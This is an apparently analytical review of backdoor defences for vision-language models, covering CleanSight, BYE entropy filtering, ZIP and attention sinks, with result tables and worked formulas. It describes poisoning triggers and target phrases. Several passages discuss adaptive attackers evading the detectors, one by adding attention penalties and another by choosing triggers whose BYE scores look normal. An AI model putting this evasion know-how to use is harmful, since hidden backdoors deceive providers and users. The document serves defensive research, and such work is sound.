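| Attack | ASR before → after | Clean score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 100 → 0% | 62.9 → 62.6 |
| Blend | 100 → 0% | 67.1 → 68.4 |
| ISSBA (invisible, different in each image) | 98.8 → 0% | 65.5 → 63.0 |
| WaNet (warping) | 100 → 0% | 68.1 → 68.1 |
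| TrojVLM | 100 → 3.1% | 68.4 → 65.5 |
| VLOOD | 100 → 0% | 53.7 → 65.0 |

A later comparison in the paper lists an ASR of 3.1% for ISSBA, with the same clean score, so one of the two ASR figures is probably an error. On three other datasets, ASR after treatment never exceeds 4.7%. The clean scores mostly don't drop much, but there are exceptions. On OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, the score of the model attacked with VLOOD drops from 66.5 to 53.3.

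The defence also works on other models. On four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, it cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for patch, Blend and ISSBA triggers. On LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned with LoRA, the attack success rate for the patch trigger is 5.1% after the defence is applied.

Poisoning half the training data could make the attention pattern unrealistically strong, but the supplement also reports experiments with much lower poisoning rates. At 1%, which would be 30 of the 3,000 samples, the patch attack still succeeds 100% of the time and CleanSight detects every triggered input. At 0.1%, the attacks fail to implant a backdoor. The patch attack's success at 1% contrasts with the failure of most patch attacks in *BackdoorVLM*, though the training setups differ too much for a direct comparison.

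### What blocking attention proves

Zhang and colleagues argue that CleanSight shows that attention stealing is a cause of the backdoor behaviour, because the behaviour stops when they suppress the tokens with attention spikes. Their own control complicates this claim, because when they removed a random 90% of the image tokens instead of pruning targeted ones, ASR stayed at 100% for the patch and Blend and 98.8% for ISSBA.

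This result is surprising for the patch. The 30-pixel patch would cover about nine tokens of an image at LLaVA-1.5's input size, and fewer if the original image was larger. A random 90% of the image tokens would include all nine in about 39% of cases (0.9⁹), so ASR should have dropped well below 100% if only those nine carried the trigger. The trigger's information has probably spread to other tokens. The vision encoder mixes information between squares of the image before the language model receives them, and the first 12 layers of the language model can pass it on to later image tokens.

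CleanSight's pruning may also remove a good part of the image along with the trigger. In the main experiments, the pruning threshold τ is 0.0001. If a head put just 6% of its attention on the image, spread evenly over 576 tokens, every token would be above that threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that a threshold ten times higher also brings ASR close to zero, but even 0.001 is below the weight each token would get if a head spread all of its attention evenly over the image. The answers remain good, and the researchers suggest that the model has already extracted the necessary visual information by the middle layers.

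CleanSight's success therefore shows that the backdoor depends on access to certain image tokens after layer 12, but it doesn't show that the backdoor depends on the unusual amount of attention those tokens get. To test whether the amount matters, a researcher could reduce attention to the trigger to the level that the same squares get in a clean image, instead of blocking it, and check whether the model still gives the attacker's answer.

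The shift in attention appears before the answer changes, which fits a causal account. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate vectors into word probabilities, to see which answer is most likely at each layer. When the backdoored model receives a triggered input whose right answer is "Yes", probability gradually shifts to "You", the first word of the attacker's phrase, between layers 24 and 32. The shift in attention is already detectable at layer 10.

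Another approach is to try to build a backdoor without the abnormal attention. Zhang and colleagues simulated attackers who know about CleanSight and add a penalty to the training loss. The penalties aimed at three things:

| Penalty on | Patch: ASR before → after | Blend | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high ratio of image to text attention | 100 → 0% | 99.6 → 0% | 98.4 → 7.4% |
| A high CleanSight score | 88.4 → 0% | 98.8 → 0% | 52.7 → 4.2% |
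| Uneven attention over the image | 89.4 → 0% | 97.6 → 0% | 100 → 0% |

CleanSight still flagged at least 92% of triggered inputs in every case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor has to redirect attention towards the trigger, and that hiding this shift completely would stop the backdoor from working.

That conclusion goes further than the results. CleanSight could still tell the inputs apart, so the penalties evidently didn't make the attention normal, but a stronger penalty might do better. The attackers may also have had few ways to change the attention, because training in the paper's default setup changes only the connecting network and leaves the attention heads' parameters as they were. The trigger gets more attention because the retrained network turns it into vectors that those heads respond to strongly. An attacker who also trains the heads, as is often done with LoRA,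 has more ways to shape where attention goes. But an attacker who can only contribute training samples can't add a penalty to the loss, and in that case the experiments are fairly good evidence that an ordinary image backdoor disturbs attention.

### Attention sinks

Attention can also concentrate without a backdoor. Language models tend to put heavy weight on a few tokens that carry little meaning, called attention sinks, such as the marker at the start of the sequence, a full stop or a line break. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that multimodal models also have sinks among the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5, for example, puts a lot of attention on the same few irrelevant squares of the image, mostly in the background, whether it is processing the word "knife" or "cup".

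Kang and colleagues can identify these tokens without looking at the attention weights. In a sink, a few particular numbers in the token's vector are extremely large. For a token with vector x of length D, they calculate

φ(x) = max |x_d| / √( (1/D) Σⱼ xⱼ² )

where the maximum is over a small set of positions d that depends on the underlying language model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the positions are 1415 and 2533. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20, which means that one of the two numbers is at least 20 times the token's root-mean-square value. The same positions are extreme in the start marker, so image sinks and text sinks seem to come from the same mechanism.

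When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the image sinks, the model performed about as well as before. Blocking the same number of random image tokens made its performance much worse. They also found that sinks add smaller vectors to the text tokens than other image tokens do, despite the sinks' high attention weights.

Other researchers disagree about how much the model needs the sinks. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues that sinks passed on from the vision encoder play a crucial role. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks and has its own, which look almost the same in every image. The two papers may partly be discussing different tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that different computations can produce similar-looking sinks, and that researchers have lacked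 a practical way to tell the computations apart.

Sinks also depend on the layer. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, asked a model about a scene with a menu board and a wall clock. In the middle layers, attention went to the board when the question was about the price of an espresso and to the clock when it was about the time. In early and final layers, it stayed on nearly the same few regions whatever the question. They measured this by checking how much the 5% of image tokens with the most attention in each layer overlap between questions about the same image.

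Song and Yoo's results suggest that concentrated attention can be normal in both the early layers and the last few. This complicates two accounts of backdoored models. Rong and colleagues describe attention on clean images as broad and stable across layers, while Jiang and colleagues describe attention in the early layers as normal and fairly broad, and look for hijacking in the last few. A hot spot in the final layers is therefore weak evidence of a trigger unless clean images lack it. The middle layers, where CleanSight takes its measurements, are a better place to look because attention there normally follows the question.

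Sinks may also help explain why PurMM does so little damage to clean images. PurMM zeroes some of the tokens with the most attention in every image, without first checking whether the image is suspicious. In a clean image, many of these tokens are probably sinks. If Kang and colleagues are right that the model barely uses sinks, zeroing them should reduce accuracy only slightly.

The removal experiments show that a trigger differs from a sink. Removing a trigger changes the answer from the attacker's phrase to, usually, the correct one, whereas blocking a sink hardly changes it. A filter that uses only attention weights doesn't test this, so it can't tell whether a single hot spot is a trigger or a sink. It has to rely on differences between samples. Sinks that appear in every sample then do little harm unless their strength varies between clean images, for example because some photographs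 have a large plain background.

A black square could attract some attention even without a backdoor, since it is as featureless as the background regions where attention sinks tend to form. Comparing clean and patched images in a backdoored model can't rule this out. The missing comparison is a model fine-tuned only on clean data and shown the same patched images. If its attention also moved to the square, part of the apparent attention collapse would come from the square's appearance rather than the poisoning.

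## Filtering training samples by attention entropy

BYE looks for poisoned samples by comparing training samples with one another. It computes the entropy of each sample's attention and removes the samples that form a separate low-entropy group.

A provider that used BYE would go through these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole suspect dataset, including any poison.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on every training sample, with the image and question as input, and record the attention from the first generated token to each image token.
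3. In each layer, average the attention over the heads and calculate its entropy.
4. In each layer, fit two bell curves to the entropies of all the samples and measure how far apart the curves are.
5. Keep only the layers in which the curves are far enough apart.
6. Average each sample's entropy over those layers.
7. Fit two bell curves to the averages and remove the samples in the lower group.
8. Fine-tune the model again on the remaining samples.

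The first step implants the backdoor on purpose. The original model hasn't learned to respond to a black square, so its attention would reveal little. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to the square, which changes its attention in a way the filter can measure. BYE can therefore only find poison that the model has at least partly learned to react to.

Step 2 doesn't use the answers in the training file, so the filter would work the same way even if the attacker's answer were an ordinary one, as long as the trigger still drew the model's attention.

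### The formulas

As in the attention maps, mₜ is the average weight on image token t over all the heads in a layer. The entropy of a sample in layer l is

H⁽ˡ⁾ = −Σₜ mₜ ln mₜ

BYE averages the heads before it calculates the entropy, so a single head that concentrates on the trigger barely affects the score. If that head puts 64% of its image attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is 2.94. But if the other 31 heads attend evenly to the whole image, the entropy of the averaged weights is 6.32, close to the maximum of 6.36. A sample gets a clearly low score only if many heads in the layer concentrate on the same spot.

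For each layer, the method then fits a Gaussian mixture of two bell curves, with centres μ, standard deviations σ and shares π, to the entropies of all the samples. Rong and colleagues measure the distance between the two with what they call the Bimodal Separation Index (BSI):

BSI = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

They keep the layers with a BSI of at least 2.0. They explain that this requires the centres to be further apart than the combined standard deviation, but the formula requires them to be at least twice that far apart. If both curves have the same standard deviation, their centres must be at least 2.83 standard deviations apart. For comparison, two equally large groups with the same standard deviation start to show up as two humps in a histogram when their centres are 2 standard deviations apart, or at a BSI of 1.41.

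The index does not include the shares π, so a layer could qualify just as well with a lower group of ten unusual images as with one of a thousand poisoned images.

The last formula averages a sample's entropy over the set S of layers that passed:

H̄ = (1/|S|) Σ H⁽ˡ⁾, summed over the layers l in S

In their introduction, Rong and colleagues describe selecting and weighting the informative layers, but their formula gives each selected layer the same weight. Layers whose entropies vary more therefore have more influence on the result.

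### A worked example

Take a map from ScienceQA with the black square on four of its 576 image tokens. Perfectly even attention would have an entropy of 6.36. Now suppose that the four trigger tokens get 60% of the image attention, 15% each, and the other 572 tokens share the remaining 40% evenly. The entropy is then

H = −4 × 0.15 × ln 0.15 − 0.4 × ln(0.4/572) ≈ 1.138 + 2.906 ≈ 4.04

Attention on a clean image isn't perfectly even either. Suppose that in one layer the clean samples centre on 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the poisoned ones on 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The index is

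BSI = (5.2 − 3.9) / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 1.3 / 0.5 = 2.6

and BYE keeps the layer. A layer with the same standard deviations and centres of 5.4 and 5.0 would have a BSI of 0.8, and BYE would ignore it.

Suppose three layers pass. The poisoned map has entropies of 3.7, 4.0 and 4.4, averaging 4.03. A clean map with a question about one tiny island has 4.2, 5.1 and 5.4, averaging 4.9. The clean map looks poisoned in the first layer alone, because the model's attention is concentrated on the island. The other two layers raise its average towards the clean group.

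If the averages follow the same two bell curves as the layer above, and 10% of the samples are poisoned, the line between the groups falls at about 4.42. BYE would catch about 90% of the poisoned samples and remove 0.5% of the clean ones, for a precision of about 95%. In practice, averaging over several layers should make both groups narrower and easier to separate.

### Do the weights add up to 1?

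The preprint by Rong and colleagues does not make clear whether they rescaled the image weights to sum to 1 before calculating the entropy. Its introduction mentions a "normalized attention distribution", but the formulas contain no rescaling step. Liu and colleagues, who later re-tested BYE, write its entropy with weights that sum to less than 1.

Without rescaling, the score mixes two quantities. Let α be the share of all attention that goes to the image, and let H be the entropy of the rescaled weights mₜ/α. Then

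−Σₜ mₜ ln mₜ = α (H − ln α)

The score now depends on both how much attention the image gets and how evenly that attention is spread. In the worked example, the centres are 5.2 for clean samples and 3.9 for poisoned ones. If the image gets 30% of the attention in both, the unrescaled scores are 1.92 and 1.53, so the poisoned sample still scores lower. But if the trigger also raises the image's share to 40%, the poisoned sample's score rises to 1.93 and the gap disappears. With a larger share, the order reverses, and BYE would remove clean samples and keep poisoned ones.

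Such a rise is realistic, because Zhang and colleagues found that triggers shift attention from the question to the image. The two effects of a trigger would then push the unrescaled score in opposite directions.

One of the baselines in the BYE experiments suggests that Rong and colleagues rescaled the image attention. It flags every sample with an entropy below 4.5. Without rescaling, even attention spread evenly over 576 tokens would reach 4.5 only if the image got about two thirds of all the attention. In the middle layers the image usually gets much less than the text, so nearly every sample would be flagged. A filter that flags everything has an F1 score of 18% at a poisoning rate of 10%, whereas this baseline scored between 29% and 72% on LLaVA-1.5. This evidence is indirect, so anyone building their own version of BYE would be wise to rescale explicitly.

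The number of image tokens also affects entropy. In a model that uses more tokens for larger images, four times as many tokens raise the maximum entropy by ln 4, or 1.39, which is more than the gap between the two groups in the worked example. Large and small images could then form separate groups. Dividing each image's entropy by its maximum possible value would remove most of this effect, but the published formulas don't include this step.

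### Results against random dropping and ZIP

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, using the four datasets and the black-square attack described earlier. They compared BYE with two alternatives, dropping a random fifth of the training data and zero-shot image purification (ZIP), a defence that Yucheng Shi and colleagues published in 2023.

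Each entry in the table gives clean performance first and attack success rate second:

| Model and dataset | Random dropping | ZIP | BYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 89.5 / 97.1% | 80.0 / 66.5% | 89.6 / 0.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 81.0 / 81.8% | 77.6 / 68.0% | 83.4 / 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | 67.6 / 81.5% | 36.9 / 6.6% | 70.6 / 1.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, RSVQA | 72.4 / 99.7% | 62.6 / 5.8% | 72.8 / 0% |
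| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 91.9 / 93.4% | 70.5 / 73.5% | 92.1 / 9.0% |
| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 89.5 / 92.6% | 86.9 / 75.8% | 90.0 / 6.9% |
| InternVL2.5, Flickr30k | 47.8 / 76.2% | 29.6 / 34.0% | 47.2 / 12.4% |
| InternVL2.5, RSVQA | 65.4 / 98.3% | 54.4 / 10.3% | 66.1 / 7.2% |

BYE has the lowest ASR in every row. On LLaVA-1.5 the backdoor is practically gone, but on InternVL2.5 it still works on 7% to 12% of triggered images. In the abstract of the final paper (NeurIPS 2025), Rong and colleagues describe the attack success rates as near zero, which fits LLaVA-1.5 better than InternVL2.5. If the model inspected machine parts, a 7% chance of getting a faulty part through might well be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

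BYE hardly reduces clean performance. The largest loss compared with undefended fine-tuning is 2.1 points, for LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA, where random dropping causes a similar loss. In five of the eight cases, clean performance is slightly higher with BYE than without a defence. The tables report single figures without a range, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

Random dropping is more a control than a defence, since it leaves the poisoning rate at about 10%. Its results show that BYE's benefit comes from choosing the right samples.

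ZIP works on the images that users send to the finished model. According to Zhang and colleagues, it first damages an image to destroy any trigger, for example by blurring it and removing the colour. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then restores the lost content. The backdoor stays in the model, and clean images are treated the same way as triggered ones.

This treatment explains why ZIP lowers clean performance so much. LLaVA-1.5's caption score on Flickr30k falls from 71.0 to 36.9, and InternVL2.5's accuracy on ScienceQA falls from 91.5% to 70.5%. *SemPurify* (2026), which presents another way to purify images, points out that the restoration can still alter fine visual details. Science diagrams and questions about colours or small labels often depend on such details.

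ZIP is also fairly weak against patch triggers. *Lite-BD* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. ZIP cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 6.4% for Blend and from 100% to 5.4% for WaNet, but the rate for the patch stayed at 100%. *BadToken* (2025), a study of backdoors that alter particular words in a multimodal model's answer, similarly reports that patch triggers largely survived purification on LLaVA. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to its treating the whole image uniformly, whatever the trigger looks like. A blur strong enough to destroy a faint pattern may leave a solid black square easy to recognise.

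The comparison with ZIP is therefore only modest evidence for BYE. In addition, ZIP has to work with a model that someone else has already trained, while BYE can change the training data and retrain. Another training-data filter would have been a closer comparison, such as activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers. It groups training samples by a network's internal activity, much as BYE groups them by attention.

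In these experiments, an even simpler filter, counting the most common answers, would have found all the poisoned samples within minutes. They all have the answer "Backdoor Attack!", which appears in a tenth of the science questions, while the other answers are single letters. BYE doesn't use the answers, so its results don't depend on this shortcut, but an attack with a plausible target answer would have been a more realistic test. The attention collapse could also be weaker if such a target were harder for the model to learn.

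### Which poisoned samples BYE catches

The filter's precision is above 92% in all eight cases, so few of the samples it removes are clean. Recall varies more, from 80% to almost 100%. It follows the success rate that the attack had without a defence:

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5: precision / recall | LLaVA-1.5: ASR without defence | InternVL2.5: precision / recall | InternVL2.5: ASR without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
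| ScienceQA | 98.8 / 94.7% | 97.3% | 92.4 / 97.9% | 97.1% |
| IconQA | 99.9 / 86.4% | 87.9% | 98.9 / 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Flickr30k | 95.8 / 80.3% | 82.8% | 95.7 / 82.0% | 76.6% |
| RSVQA | 99.8 / 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.1 / 99.8% | 99.8% |

The largest difference between recall and undefended ASR is 5.4 percentage points, for InternVL2.5 on Flickr30k, and the difference is less than 2.6 points in six of the eight cases. Rong and colleagues don't discuss this match, but a natural explanation is that attention collapses only on images where the backdoor fires. If the model doesn't respond to the square in a fifth of the captioning images, its attention on those images stays normal, and BYE classifies them as clean.

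The match doesn't prove the explanation, because recall is measured on the training images and ASR on the test images. A researcher could test the explanation directly by running the backdoored model on the poisoned training samples and comparing BYE's recall on those that produce "Backdoor Attack!" with its recall on the rest.

On Flickr30k with LLaVA-1.5, BYE misses almost a fifth of the poisoned samples, yet the retrained model gives the attacker's phrase for only 1.4% of triggered images. If the explanation above is right, this is partly because the missed samples are the ones from which the model had trouble learning the trigger. There may also be too few of them. In the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark, most of the patch attacks failed with about 200 poisoned samples, which is roughly the number that remains here.

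The InternVL2.5 result on RSVQA is harder to explain. BYE catches 99.8% of the poisoned samples, but the retrained model still gives the attacker's phrase, "Backdoor Attack!", for 7.2% of triggered images. For LLaVA-1.5 the rate falls to 0%, even though BYE misses slightly more of its poisoned samples. Ordinary error is an unlikely explanation for the 7.2%, because a model trained on normal answers about satellite images would hardly produce that phrase.

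The last step of the algorithm may be one reason. Rong and colleagues fine-tune the model again on the cleaned data, but don't make clear whether they start from the original model or the backdoored one. If they started from the backdoored one, traces of the backdoor could survive. This would be more likely in InternVL2.5, for which they used a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) of 0.00004, a fifth of the rate for LLaVA-1.5. A provider can avoid this risk by discarding the first fine-tuned model after the measurements and starting again from the original.

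### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each part contributes, Rong and colleagues ran BYE without layer selection, without the Gaussian mixture, and without either. In the versions without the mixture, they flagged samples with entropy below 4.5. F1 fell in every version, and most when both parts were missing.

The value of selecting layers is clearest from an experiment in which they varied the BSI threshold. The results match those for LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA:

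| Minimum BSI | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.1% | 95.2% | 63.9% |
| 0.5 | 67.8% | 94.5% | 79.0% |
| 1.0 | 96.9% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 1.5 | 97.8% | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| 2.0 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| 2.5 | 96.7% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| 3.0 | No layer passes | No layer passes | No layer passes |

With a threshold of 0, BYE uses every layer, and more than half of the samples it removes are clean. In many layers, entropy evidently depends more on the image and the question than on the trigger. Those layers add noise to the average, which places some clean samples in the lower-entropy group.

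Rong and colleagues summarise the experiment as a trade-off in which a lower threshold gives higher recall and lower precision. The precision figures mostly fit this summary, but the recall figures don't, since recall is highest at a threshold of 2.5. Thresholds between 1.0 and 2.5 perform similarly, with F1 between 93.7% and 96.7%.

The method stops working abruptly when the threshold rises above 2.5, so the best layer must have a BSI between 2.5 and 3.0, even though the trigger is conspicuous, a tenth of the data is poisoned, and the attack succeeds 97% of the time. A weaker attack might produce a best layer with a BSI of 1.8. BYE would then have no layers to average at the recommended threshold, so it would presumably remove nothing. A threshold of 1.0 would let BYE use layers with weaker signals, and it lowered F1 by only three points in this experiment.

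A high threshold could protect a clean dataset from losing its lower-entropy group, and no other part of BYE can do this. A clean dataset that mixes two kinds of task could still pass the test, since questions about a small label, for example, might produce low entropy and questions about a whole scene high entropy. Rong and colleagues don't report running BYE on unpoisoned data, so their results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

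Two alternatives to the Gaussian mixture were tested for the final split. A fixed cut-off at 4.5 gives F1 scores between 27% and 72%. K-means, the clustering method that PurMM also uses, does about as well as the mixture, with a difference of less than 0.3 points of F1 in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the mixture is ahead by 2.4 points on IconQA with LLaVA-1.5 and by 3.3 points on Flickr30k with InternVL2.5.

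When each sample has a single number, K-means puts the cutoff halfway between the averages of the two groups, regardless of their sizes and spreads. In the worked example, the cutoff would be near 4.6 instead of 4.42. This would catch about 96% of the poisoned samples instead of 90%, but it would also remove 2% of the clean ones instead of 0.5%.

The comparison therefore supports setting the cut-off from the data, with either method. The fixed cut-off was bound to do badly because Rong and colleagues used 4.5 for every model and task, even though typical entropies differ between them. They chose the mixture partly because they expect it to be more robust when few samples are poisoned, but they tested both methods only at a poisoning rate of 10%.

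### Does BYE need supervision?

Rong and colleagues claim in both versions of the abstract that BYE requires no clean supervision, auxiliary labels or model modifications. This is largely true for a provider that runs the filter. The provider needs the suspect dataset and the model, but nobody has to label any samples as clean or poisoned.

Rong and colleagues did use labels to develop the filter. To justify the threshold of 2.0, they calculated precision, recall and F1 at seven settings and recommended the one with the highest F1. They could calculate these scores only because they had planted the poison themselves and knew where it was. A provider with a suspicious dataset can't do this, so it has to trust that a threshold chosen on science questions with black squares also suits its own data and an unknown attacker.

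There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. F1 changes little for thresholds between 1.0 and 2.5, so the result on ScienceQA doesn't depend on an exact value. Rong and colleagues also give no other threshold for the remaining datasets or for InternVL2.5, and the method works there as well. These seven further combinations of model and dataset are a reasonable test of whether the threshold carries over to new tasks, but a poor test of whether it carries over to new attacks, because all seven use the same trigger, target phrase and poisoning rate.

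Because BYE has no labels, it also has to assume that the low-entropy group is the poisoned one. If a trigger raised the entropy, BYE would remove the wrong samples, and if the trigger left the entropy unchanged, BYE would remove an arbitrary group. The provider couldn't tell from the output that either had happened.

A provider could reduce this risk with little effort by looking at some of the removed samples. If they all have a black square or the same odd answer, the filter has probably worked. If they are ordinary pictures with questions about small objects, it has probably found a difference between tasks. This check doesn't need labels in advance, but it adds a person to a procedure that Rong and colleagues describe as fully unsupervised.

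### Other patches and untested conditions

Rong and colleagues also varied the trigger on ScienceQA with LLaVA-1.5, again with 10% of the samples poisoned:

| Trigger | Precision | Recall | CP after retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square in the centre | 98.8% | 94.7% | 89.6% | 0.05% |
| Black square in a random place | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.6% | 0.19% |
| Checkerboard patch in the centre | 80.1% | 95.8% | 88.0% | 0.04% |
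| Several patches | 78.8% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 1.16% |

Entropy doesn't depend on where the attention falls, so BYE should work even when the trigger's position varies, and the result for randomly placed triggers supports this.

The preprint reports an F1 score of 93.56% for this trigger, which can't be right because F1 always lies between precision and recall, listed as 92.93% and 93.08%. Those figures give an F1 of 93.00%, so at least one of the three numbers must be a misprint. The preprint's main results also report a 3.08-point gain in clean performance on IconQA, but the scores listed differ by 2.88 points. Neither error affects the conclusions.

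The filter does worse on the checkerboard and the test with several patches. Precision drops to about 80%, so about one in five removed samples is clean, but recall stays high enough for the retrained model to lose the backdoor almost completely. Rong and colleagues included the several-patch test to imitate an attacker who knows about BYE and tries to make attention less concentrated. This lowers F1 from 96.7% to 83.4%, but the attack still fails.

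The attacker in the test adapts only mildly, by changing what the trigger looks like and hoping that the attention pattern changes with it. A more determined attacker could fine-tune an openly available model on candidate triggers, calculate the BYE scores and keep the trigger whose scores are most normal. This attacker would need a copy of the provider's model or a similar one, but would still only have to contribute training samples.

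Some of the paper's broader claims go beyond these tests. Comparing BYE with SentiNet, the older defence for image classifiers, Rong and colleagues write that BYE doesn't assume a localised trigger and can detect triggers that vary in location, size or meaning. They tested different locations, but each square had the same size relative to its image. All the triggers were patches, and low entropy indicates a trigger only if the trigger covers a small part of the image. BYE did much worse when Liu and colleagues later tried it on other triggers and newer models.

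Rong and colleagues name two limitations. BYE works offline, on a complete dataset before the final training, and they haven't tried building it into training or using it on data that arrives over time. They also studied only a single round of fine-tuning. A customer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly could introduce poisoned samples in more than one round. If an earlier round had already planted the backdoor, removing the poisoned samples from the newest dataset and retraining from the backdoored model would leave that backdoor in place.

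## Why entropy misses some triggers and some models

Rong and colleagues tested BYE only on patch triggers, and only on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. In the paper that introduces TCAP, Liu and colleagues argue mathematically that attention entropy should miss triggers that cover the whole image. They then re-tested BYE on four such triggers and a patch, and on two newer models.

### Two upper bounds

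Suppose that a share a of the first generated token's attention goes to the image, and that all of it falls on the s tokens that contain the trigger. For a fixed total, entropy is highest when the tokens have equal weights, here a/s each, so

H ≤ −s · (a/s) ln(a/s) = a ln(s/a)

If the trigger covers all T image tokens, the same reasoning gives

H ≤ a ln(T/a)

With a = 0.4, a patch on 4 tokens and an image of 576 tokens, the bounds are 0.92 and 2.91. These figures use the raw attention weights, which sum to a. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 changes the bounds to ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 576 = 6.36.

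The first bound implies that if a patch takes all the image attention, it must produce low entropy. The second implies much less because it applies to every image, with or without a trigger. It allows a global trigger to leave entropy high but doesn't imply that one will.

To close that gap, Liu and colleagues assume that fine-tuning optimises attention for detecting the trigger, and that detecting a global trigger requires even attention over the whole image. They call this framework idealised. A real model may not need the whole trigger. The waves in a SIG trigger repeat across the image, so a few squares could be enough to recognise them. The model might then concentrate its attention on those squares, which would lower entropy.

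The patch bound depends on complete collapse. If only a share q of the image attention lands on the patch and the rest spreads evenly, the rescaled entropy can be as high as

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + q ln s + (1 − q) ln(T − s)

For the same 4-token patch, the entropy is 2.21 when the patch gets 90% of the image attention, 4.04 at 60% and 5.86 at 20%. Clean samples in the earlier worked example centred on 5.2. A patch could therefore get a fifth of the image attention, almost 30 times what an even spread would give it, without making the sample's entropy stand out.

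### BYE on five triggers and three models

Liu and colleagues ran the re-test on ScienceQA, again with 10% of the samples poisoned. BYE's F1 scores were:

| Trigger | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 97.87% | 6.71% | 25.05% |
| Blend | 0.00% | 2.82% | 15.88% |
| SIG | 9.94% | 7.72% | 9.80% |
| WaNet | 4.01% | 8.44% | 16.64% |
| FTrojan | 9.58% | 9.20% | 17.30% |

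A filter that flagged every sample would score 18%, and BYE scores higher in only two of the 15 cases, both with patches.

A faulty copy of BYE is an unlikely explanation, because the score for patches on InternVL2.5 is slightly above the 95.08% that Rong and colleagues reported. The set-ups do differ, because Liu and colleagues trained for five passes instead of three and took their triggers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attack code. Their list of settings omits the layer-selection threshold they used for BYE.

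F1 hides what kind of failure occurred, but precision and recall reveal it. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the share of the dataset that a filter discards is 0.1 × recall / precision. For patches on Qwen3-VL, recall is 99.87% and precision 14.53%, so BYE discarded about 69% of the data. The next table gives the share discarded, followed by the poisoning rate in what was left:

| Trigger | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
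|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 10% / 0.4% | 12% / 10.5% | 69% / 0.04% |
| Blend | Unknown | 91% / 97% | 58% / 11% |
| SIG | 14% / 10% | 12% / 10% | 60% / 16% |
| WaNet | 13% / 11% | 94% / 93% | 62% / 11% |
| FTrojan | 7% / 10% | 12% / 10% | 59% / 10% |

In most cases, the poisoning rate after filtering stays close to the original 10%, as it would if BYE had discarded samples at random. For Blend on InternVL2.5, BYE removed no poisoned samples, so precision and recall are both zero and don't show how much data it discarded. It probably removed many clean samples, because the retrained model's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 89.5%, whereas discarding a random fifth of the data lowered it by only 1.4 points.

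Liu and colleagues conclude from the patch results that recent models do not necessarily show attention collapse. This fits the results for LLaVA-NeXT, where BYE caught only 7.4% of the patched samples, fewer than a random selection of the same size would have. The model had clearly learned to react to the patch, since TCAP found almost all the patched samples.

The conclusion fits Qwen3-VL less well. BYE caught nearly every patched sample, so those samples did have fairly low entropy, but it also discarded about 65% of the clean samples. With each of the four global triggers, it discarded around 60% of the data. The two bell curves seem to have split the ordinary samples into two groups, and the patched samples fell into the lower-entropy group.

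### When the poisoned samples have the higher entropy

BYE's worst result was for Blend on LLaVA-NeXT, where most poisoned samples were in the higher-entropy group. Of the 6,218 training samples, BYE kept about 550, and roughly 530 of those were poisoned.

Liu and colleagues then retrained the model on the data left after filtering. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 89.2% to 0%, and the share of triggered images for which it gave the attacker's phrase rose from 96.0% to 100%. With hardly any normal examples in the data, the model had presumably learned to answer "Backdoor Attack!" to everything. The same happened on PhD, a set of yes-or-no questions that tests whether models describe things that aren't in the image.

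The paper's text reports "0.00% detection accuracy" for these two cases, but its results for ScienceQA list a recall of 14.31%. The 0.00% figure matches the retrained model's clean accuracy.

WaNet had a similar effect on LLaVA-NeXT. BYE kept about 370 samples, of which about 350 were poisoned.

Entropy was informative in the Blend case, but BYE discarded the wrong group. If it had discarded the higher-entropy group, its precision would have been about 97% and its recall 86%. Discarding whichever group is smaller, on the assumption that most of the data is clean, would fix this case but fail on Qwen3-VL with patches. There the smaller group was the clean one, so the rule would have discarded good samples and kept all but a few of the poisoned ones. A provider would still notice that something was wrong if a filter marked 91% of a dataset for removal, and could stop before retraining.

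The reason a global trigger would raise entropy is uncertain. Liu and colleagues point to the trigger's diffuse pattern, which fits their assumption that the model has to attend to the whole image to detect it. Two other explanations draw on measurements by Rong, Huang and colleagues in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026).

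A trigger can draw more attention to the image as a whole, as was found in LLaVA-1.5 with a patch trigger. If BYE's score uses raw attention weights, as Liu and colleagues write it, this increase alone would raise the score.

The other explanation is that a triggered model stops using the question. On an ordinary map, the question about the highlighted country directs attention to one island, which lowers entropy. Rong and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to give the attacker's answer even when random words replace the question. If the question no longer directs attention and a global trigger has no single location to focus on, attention could be more evenly spread than on a clean image. Nobody has tested either explanation on LLaVA-NeXT.

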